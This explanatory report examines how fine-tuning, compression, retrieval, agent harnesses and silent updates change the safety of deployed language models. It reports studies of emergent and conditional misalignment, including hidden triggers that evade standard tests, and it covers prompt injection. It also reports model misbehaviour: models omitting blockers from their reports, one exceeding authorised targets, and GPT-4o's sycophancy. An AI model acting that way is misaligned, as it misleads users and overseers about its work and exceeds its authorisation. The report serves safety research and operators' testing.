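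The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. For example, if safety training lowers the probability of the opening to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9, the model gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If fine-tuning then raises the probability of the opening to 0.2, the total rises to 18%, even though the probability of the rest hasn't changed. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples could easily have this effect, because most of them open with a helpful reply. The detailed measurements come from fine-tuning on harmful examples, where the first few tokens changed most, but Qi and colleagues think the early tokens matter with harmless data too.

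### Training on harmless data

Researchers already knew by then that harmless data could weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's recommended settings. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. For Llama-2, they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. After training each model for one pass through the data, they gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

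| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama-2 gave one very harmful answer before fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset and about 53 afterward. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through the data did not always. Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning than for most other kinds of requests.

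Both models are now old, and OpenAI scheduled the last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in autumn 2026. Newer models have the same problem, though it depends heavily on the data. The largest comparison cited here is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, using five harmless datasets and repeating each run with three random seeds. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

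Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals the most. With LoRA, training on Alpaca weakened them in all 21 runs on the seven main models, training on Dolly in 18, and training on a set of coding instructions in 15. The median increases in compliance with harmful requests were 22, 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Training on maths word problems or medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on general instructions, and with up to 84% when all its weights were trained.

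Other studies differ somewhat on which data weakens safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an earlier finding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats do the most harm. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), maths problems, film-review data and code all weakened the safety of Llama-2 and Mistral models. An operator can't tell from the subject of its data whether a fine-tuned model will still refuse harmful requests. The furniture shop's old chats might have the same effect as Alpaca or as the medical questions.

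Training on specialised business data can also make models less safe. *SafeCOMM* (2025) tested models trained on telecommunications data. On one benchmark, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.0% to 36.7%. Two other models had instead gone through *continued pre-training*, in which a model reads large amounts of specialist text, and had received no safety training afterwards. They gave harmful answers to roughly three-quarters of the requests. Companies that customise models this way, including Thomson Reuters, may face a similar risk, though Thomson Reuters follows continued pre-training with several further stages of training.

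These percentages are shares of harmful requests, not of all conversations. Suppose one in 10,000 of the shop's customers asks for something dangerous, and fine-tuning raises compliance from 1% to 23%. Dangerous answers then rise from 1 to 23 per million conversations. That is a use-to-test ratio of 23, but someone reading a random sample of the shop's chats would almost certainly not notice the change.

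### What the model still recognises

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals by making the model forget which requests are harmful. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

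The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the model began its reply. Where refusals had weakened, the probes found a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, because the harmful ones had moved closer to the harmless ones. Where refusals had held, the median was 87%. The information that a request is harmful is therefore still in the model, but it no longer reliably leads to a refusal. The probes can't show whether the model uses this information. The result fits the idea that refusal depends on how the reply starts, and is evidence against simple forgetting.

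*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations from earlier research, including that safety depends on a sparse set of weights and that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. More than one of these could be true.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to refusing requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer contained a security vulnerability that was not mentioned to the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give violent or illegal advice and say that AIs should enslave humans.

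To measure this, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show similar behaviour, nor did models trained to comply with harmful requests. A third group was trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class, and this mostly removed the effect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

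The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model and the questions. It was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for GPT-4o, lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and close to zero in weaker models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers fixed in advance. The 20% is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such answers, and Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict practical harm.

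Other groups have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tasks, and in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Some of these figures may be a little high. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, which a model trained on bad financial advice can answer badly without having generalised. The same paper notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes the effect only in versions built for coding.

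There is less evidence that this happens by accident. Most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic, and researchers designed them to contain bad behaviour. When one group used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent, which an operator would be more likely to notice. Still, a software company that trained a model on its own old code could unknowingly include many vulnerabilities.

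Researchers still dispute why such narrow data has such broad effects. One explanation is that models already contain something like a villainous character from their earlier training, and that the insecure code strengthens it. The paper on the persona subspace supports this with experimental evidence. Blocking the relevant part of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a related argument, that becoming generally bad is a more stable solution than becoming bad only at code, and easier for the training process to find. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports another explanation, that models store many features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours.

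*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that nobody can yet choose between these accounts, because each rests on different models, data and training methods. It also cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice make directly harmful recommendations.

An operator could easily miss all this, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. They would probably have passed a retest that measured only refusals.

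### Quantisation, pruning and merging

Operators also change weights to save money. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round each weight. *Pruning* sets the weights that seem to matter least to zero. *Merging* combines models that started from the same original, in the simplest case by averaging their weights.

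Quantisation and pruning don't reward the model for answering more requests, so there is less reason to expect them to push behaviour in one direction. Rounding could turn a borderline refusal into an answer, or the reverse. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared models before and after compression on eight measures, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 4-bit versions did about as well as the originals and occasionally better, but compressing to 3 bits or pruning half of the weights did much more damage. Light pruning may even help, since *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that removing up to 20% of the weights made chat models more resistant to jailbreak prompts.

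Merging carries more risk because one of the models may already be unsafe. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. All three papers tested models that are now old, so an operator with a newer model would do better to rerun the safety tests on the compressed or merged version than to rely on these results.

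### Screening the data

Operators can try to prevent the damage by screening the training data, adding safety examples or changing the training method. They can also try to detect it by testing the model again afterwards.

Cloud providers already screen fine-tuning data. Microsoft, for example, rejects a job if the data contain too much hateful, violent or otherwise harmful material. This does little to prevent harm from training on datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which contain no such material. Screening can also fail when the data look meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generate sequences of numbers, and removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

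A better filter measures how each example affects the model. *DataShield* (2026) scores examples by how far they shift the model's internal state towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer on several benchmarks than the original models. The operator needs extra computation and access to the model's activations, and may lose useful examples.

People can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) presents an AI auditor that inspects training jobs for signs of this before anyone deploys the resulting model.

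### Safety examples and gentler training

Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data helps, but in the 2023 experiments it didn't restore the original level of safety. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples, the rate after training was 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, so even the best mix prevented less than half of the increase.

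Changing the training method worked better. Qi and colleagues (2025) modified the loss to strongly discourage changes to the first five tokens of a reply but only weakly discourage changes to later ones. They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with three ordinary datasets. Task scores measure overlap with a reference answer for the first two datasets and accuracy for the third.

| Training data | Harmful answers, standard method | Harmful answers, constrained method | Task score, standard | Task score, constrained |
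|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The model had started at 1.5%, so the constraint removed most of the damage. It lowered scores slightly on the first two tasks and by about four points on maths. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B hardly needed the constraint, because standard fine-tuning on the same datasets raised its rate only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. It is unclear why the two models differed so much, but the Gemma result is a good reason not to assume that fine-tuning always does harm.

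Developers could also make refusals more durable before release. When the same researchers trained Llama-2 to break off harmful answers partway, the model lost somewhat less of its safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method that affects unsafe text well past the opening of the reply.

Further training can also make a model safer than the version its developer released, if the operator trains it for safety. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company did this with NVIDIA's open models in four areas of risk. Scale AI sells such work, so it has an interest in the result, but the result is not surprising.

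### Testing again after fine-tuning

A basic retest of refusals takes little computation. Cao and colleagues measured compliance using 288 harmful requests and limited each reply to 128 tokens. If the true rate has risen from 1% to 11%, a sample of that size will estimate the new rate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the increase. Microsoft runs a test of this kind automatically before a fine-tuned model becomes available.

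The operator has to repeat the test after every training run, even if the data haven't changed. With the same model and dataset, compliance rates across Cao's three random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The standard for passing can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset had passed the company's checks but later failed them with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

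Emergent misalignment is harder to test for because some remedies hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% and 2.1% of the time. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the rates on the same questions rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates with this prompt were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

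Retraining on good examples afterwards had a similar result. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt looked like code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The resulting GPT-4o model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

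These remedies reduced misbehaviour overall, so they are still worth using. But asking the standard questions more often would not have revealed the misbehaviour that remained. An operator is much more likely to find it with test prompts that share the subject and format of its own training data. For the furniture shop, that means writing to the assistant the way customers did in the old chats.

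## Building the model into a product

An operator can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. *Integration* means adding parts around the model, such as a system prompt, documents it can consult, tools, a memory of earlier work, filters, and other models that check its replies or answer some of the questions in its place. A furniture shop that decides against fine-tuning will still do most of this before its assistant talks to a customer.

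Many of these parts change the text that the model reads. The shop's software puts the system prompt, the documents, the results of tool calls and any notes from earlier sessions into the same sequence as the customer's question, and all of it affects the reply. If the developer tested the question on its own, the model was responding to a different input. Filters and extra models mostly act on the model's input and output. They can stop a bad reply, but they also make mistakes.

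### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same weights, scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

Much of the difference comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol had a record of its moves but not of the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning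 from move to move, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth.

The harness can also change how much other settings matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the earlier Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted harness. A tester who used only the standard harness would therefore overestimate how much reasoning effort matters to customers using the adapted one.

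Other companies have reported similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The company is advertising its product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it puts every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its products use. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its recommendation is better for predicting what happens after release.

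These scores don't measure harm, but companies also use a harness to test whether a model could carry out a cyber-attack. If that harness keeps less of the earlier context than the product does, the test will understate what customers can do with the model.

A product's memory can also lose information. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary of a long session in Codex, its coding agent, may leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. A summary could presumably leave out an instruction too. If a manager at the shop tells the agent in the morning not to cancel any orders without asking, and the afternoon's summary omits this, the agent will carry on without the rule. A short test would miss this problem because it would end before the software wrote its first summary. For Astra, OpenAI has added a way to keep notes and search earlier parts of a session, which should make such losses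 less common.

### Instructions from the developer and the operator

The same model's reports on its work can be more honest in one product than in another. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper model Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, so this was a specific weakness.

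OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex, which substantially reduced the omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. People who use the model through Codex therefore get better behaviour than the model alone showed in the tests. A business that builds its own coding assistant on the same model would have to write similar instructions, and it might not know that it needs them.

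Instructions written for one model can also work less well with a newer one. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old prompts that tell it to be concise. If a shop reused such a prompt from an older model, the replies might be so short that they leave out the conditions for a refund. As with OpenAI's approval policy, the effect of the instruction depends on the model, and so does the effect of every later edit to a live prompt.

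### Retrieved documents

Many businesses want a model to answer from their own documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model. This reduces made-up answers and lets a shop, for example, update its delivery prices without retraining the model. One might also expect RAG to be safer, since the model has a reputable source to work from.

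An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested that expectation on eleven models. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, both with and without documents. The documents were the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia, out of about 20 million, that a standard keyword search ranked most relevant to the question. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The share of unsafe answers changed markedly for eight of the eleven models, with large increases when documents were present. Llama-3-8B's share rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them, and the number of categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

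To check whether the harmful information came from Wikipedia, An and colleagues had two models screen the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
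| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

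Unsafe documents were much more likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were rare. More than four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when it was given safe documents. GPT-4o was about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer with safe documents as with none. Combining a safe model with safe documents can therefore still produce an unsafe system.

When An and colleagues read some of these answers, they found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a document's description of how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on evading a pursuit. In other cases the model added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge barely changed the rate of unsafe answers, which suggests that the restriction had little effect.

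The researchers suspect that safety training covers direct questions and carries over poorly to summarising sources. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, because a reply to a request for a summary is likely to begin differently. They found that a single document could noticeably change a model's behaviour, and that more documents tended to make the behaviour worse.

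Two of the exceptions, Zephyr and Gemma-7B, are less reassuring than they look. Zephyr had little safety training for the documents to weaken. Gemma-7B seemed safe with documents mainly because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the documents well and stayed safe, so the problem isn't inevitable.

Some harmful paragraphs probably ended up in the "safe" group, because both screening models had to agree before a paragraph counted as unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, avoided this problem by choosing the documents themselves. With help from an AI model, they wrote harmful questions whose answers were in known Wikipedia articles. They put 346 of the questions to five models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic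 without the answer, and random documents on harmless topics. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | With the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
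| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so the researchers also had three safety classifiers judge the replies. The rates were lower, but the pattern was similar. Every model was most harmful when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, the rates for three models fell back to about their original level or below it, Phi's rose slightly, and only Qwen became clearly more harmful. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents did not contain the information, then supplied it from its own knowledge.

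The later study therefore only partly supports An and colleagues' findings. It confirms that a model's refusal rate without documents does not reliably predict its rate with them. But it suggests that harmless documents cause problems in only a minority of models, and that ordinary reference works are more dangerous than the first study implied. Both studies used mainly small or old models, and neither included the extra filters that a commercial product would normally have.

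The results for unrelated documents are reassuring for the furniture shop. Its collection is about sofas and delivery times, so the assistant would probably tell someone who asks about explosives that the documents don't cover the subject. But such refusals often come from a lack of information rather than the danger of the request, so they may disappear if the shop later adds a technical manual on flammable cleaning products.

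### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

A chatbot that complies with a harmful request produces text, while an agent may send an email or make a payment. Developers increasingly test chatbot and agent behavior separately. OpenAI lists one set of tests for how Astra answers difficult prompts in conversation and another for how it handles harmful requests in agentic tasks.

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model that refuses well in chat won't necessarily refuse well as an agent. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite several studies in which models became less safe once they could search for information. In one of these, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded that the decline was largely independent of what the search returned. That conclusion seems to conflict with the table above, where the content of the documents made an enormous difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that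 the earlier studies measured whole systems without controlling what the documents contained. Those studies can show that a search agent is less safe than the same model in chat, but not how much of the decline comes from acting as an agent.

A model may well behave somewhat worse as an agent, whatever it reads. Much refusal training teaches a model to refuse by beginning its reply with an apology, but an agent often begins with a command to a tool. A harmful task may also arrive in pieces. For example, looking up a customer's address and drafting a letter are both normal parts of a shop assistant's job, but together they could help someone harass an ex-partner.

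Tools also create situations that don't arise in a plain conversation. If the shop's order search stops working, the assistant can admit that it doesn't know where a wardrobe is, or it can make up a delivery date. A test without tools wouldn't show which it would do. OpenAI tests for this by giving Astra a broken search tool.

### Errors over fifty steps

Agents take many steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose the shop's agent handles a complicated return in 50 steps, and each step has a 99.5% chance of being right. If q is the reliability of a step and k the number of steps, the chance that every step is right is

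qᵏ = 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

About 22% of returns will contain at least one mistake, even though a test of single steps would find an error in only one step out of 200. If a return takes 200 steps, the chance that it has no mistakes falls to 37%.

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of being right, regardless of what happened in the others. Real errors often cluster. Suppose nine in ten returns are simple and the agent never gets them wrong, while each step in the rest is only 95% reliable. The average reliability is still 99.5% per step, but 91% of returns contain no mistakes, because the errors are concentrated in the remaining tenth of returns.

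An agent may also notice and correct mistakes. If it corrects four out of five before they affect the return, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and about 95% of the 50-step returns are right.

The estimate of 78% can also be too high, mainly because the 99.5% may come from tests of isolated steps with tidy inputs. In a real task, step 30 depends on what the agent read and wrote in the first 29, and a misread order number at the start can make later mistakes more likely. If the error rate climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the last, only about 60% of returns will have no errors. If 99.5% is the true average over all the steps, the risk is much smaller. Bunching can then only raise the share of returns without errors, and even the least favourable pattern of errors leaves that share at 75%.

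An operator can avoid relying on the formula by testing complete tasks. It also needs to count serious mistakes separately from minor ones, because a shop can tolerate many more misspelt street names than refunds to the wrong customer.

### Text written by strangers

A model in a plain chat reads what the user types. Once it is connected to email, web pages or uploaded files, it also reads text written by people the operator and user have no reason to trust. The model receives both this text and its instructions as a sequence of tokens, and has no completely reliable way to tell one from the other. If a web page contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may follow it, a problem called *prompt injection*.

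The damage a hostile message can do depends on which tools the model can use. If a shop's assistant can only look up delivery dates, the message may at worst produce a wrong answer or reveal somebody's order. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the same message could cost the shop money. Operators can limit the damage by giving the model few powers, keeping private data away from tasks that involve outside text, and requiring a person to approve important actions. Developers can test a model's general resistance to prompt injection, as OpenAI does, but they don't know which mailboxes and payment systems each operator will connect.

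Attacks developed against the bare model don't necessarily work on the product, though. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find wording that would make Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. The wording worked well without documents, but most of it failed once the model was reading retrieved paragraphs. Wording developed with the documents in place worked better, but it still lost some effectiveness because changing the question also changed which paragraphs the search returned. A failed attack on either the bare model or the product is therefore weak evidence about the other.

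### Safeguards around the model

Companies add filters, limits and approval steps to the models they release, so a test without these may make the product look worse than it is. There is good evidence for this. The instructions in Codex, the approval policy for GPT-5.6 Sol and the production safeguards in SecureBio's tests each improved the model's behaviour. Some of the most alarming published figures also come from models without their safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on very difficult or impossible tasks, but this was "without production safeguards", so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for the product.

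A safeguard's benefit depends on whether it covers the harm in question. Operators can use safety classifiers as filters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three well-known classifiers judge the same replies to harmful questions.

| Topic of the question | LlamaGuard flagged | ShieldGemma flagged | WildGuard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyber-attacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
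| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma flagged the most replies about chemical weapons and almost none about fraud. It checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, categories that largely exclude fraud. Across all topics, the three filters flagged broadly similar shares of replies (14%, 17% and 20%), so a shop that compared only the totals could easily choose the wrong one.

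If the shop's assistant gives improper refunds in 1% of conversations and a filter blocks nine in ten of them, the rate falls to 0.1%. If the filter detects only violence and hate speech, the rate stays at 1%, even if the filter did well in its own tests. A filter can also block honest customers, such as one who writes angrily about a knife that arrived broken. An operator who gets enough complaints may then loosen the filter.

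The assembled system therefore needs testing too, and current practice often leaves this out. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, focuses too much on flaws in models and too little on how models, users and other software interact. They recommend separate exercises for the model and the whole system, starting before the system is built. They don't measure how many failures such exercises would catch. But as with military equipment, problems between a shop's chatbot and its refund software may appear only when typical users try the complete system.

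## Updates that are not retested and updates that are never installed

The furniture shop might test its complete assistant, including the refund software, and be satisfied with the results. A month later, the developer may have changed the model, a filter or the servers, and the shop may have edited its system prompt. If nobody repeats the tests after such a change, the shop is relying on results for a configuration it no longer runs. Unless a system keeps learning in use, its configuration changes only when somebody changes it, but customers often can't see when that happens. The opposite failure is to leave a system unchanged when it needs an update, for example when nobody has installed an available fix.

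### Matching a test result to the system in use

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety test to the system they are using. It covered the public documents of 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them. The audit calls the connection a *chain of custody*. For a complete chain, the documents would have to give

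- the exact version of the model that the testers examined
- an identifier that customers receive through the API (the interface through which their software sends requests) and that shows which version is answering
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow the earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 providers met the full criterion. A company can fail it because of a single gap, and a company that fails may still keep complete records internally and test every change. The audit therefore shows that customers can't check whether a safety result still applies, but not that the result no longer applies.

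The audit also reports four small experiments on live systems. One looked at replies that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses from which companies serve it. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the last sent prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in all four experiments, so a result from one endpoint, language or day may not hold for another.

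The experiments can't show why the behaviour varied. Different weights, a hidden system prompt, a new filter or a change in the serving software could each have caused it, and no public record links the running system to a tested one. The experiments also can't show that any of these systems behaves worse than it did in the developer's tests. The tested configuration could have had the same differences between languages, so they may not involve an update.

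A second audit, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), scored nine developers and seven hosts on what they disclose. Seven of the developers published measured safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering them was the one tested. Eight kept public release notes, and only two of those flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek's release notes documented these changes, but a customer who never read the notes would have seen only the same name. The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, and one person assigned them, with a co-author checking the evidence.

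The same model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. *The name is not the model* compares two routes to one model. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. The model may have made the rule up, or the host may have added it without the log showing it.

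It is unclear how often differences between serving routes have misled anyone. *IBIB* (2026), a proposal for testing business AI systems, lists several such differences, including reply length limits and arithmetic precision. It found no documented case of a benchmark score that counted a route's limit as a fault in the model. It adds that proving such a case would require records that leaderboards don't keep, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

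### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

The best-documented harmful updates are those that the companies themselves have explained. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

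OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several changes in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

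OpenAI had tested the new version before release, and the automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

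The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and complaints had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, from the release to the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but OpenAI doesn't say how many received sycophantic replies.

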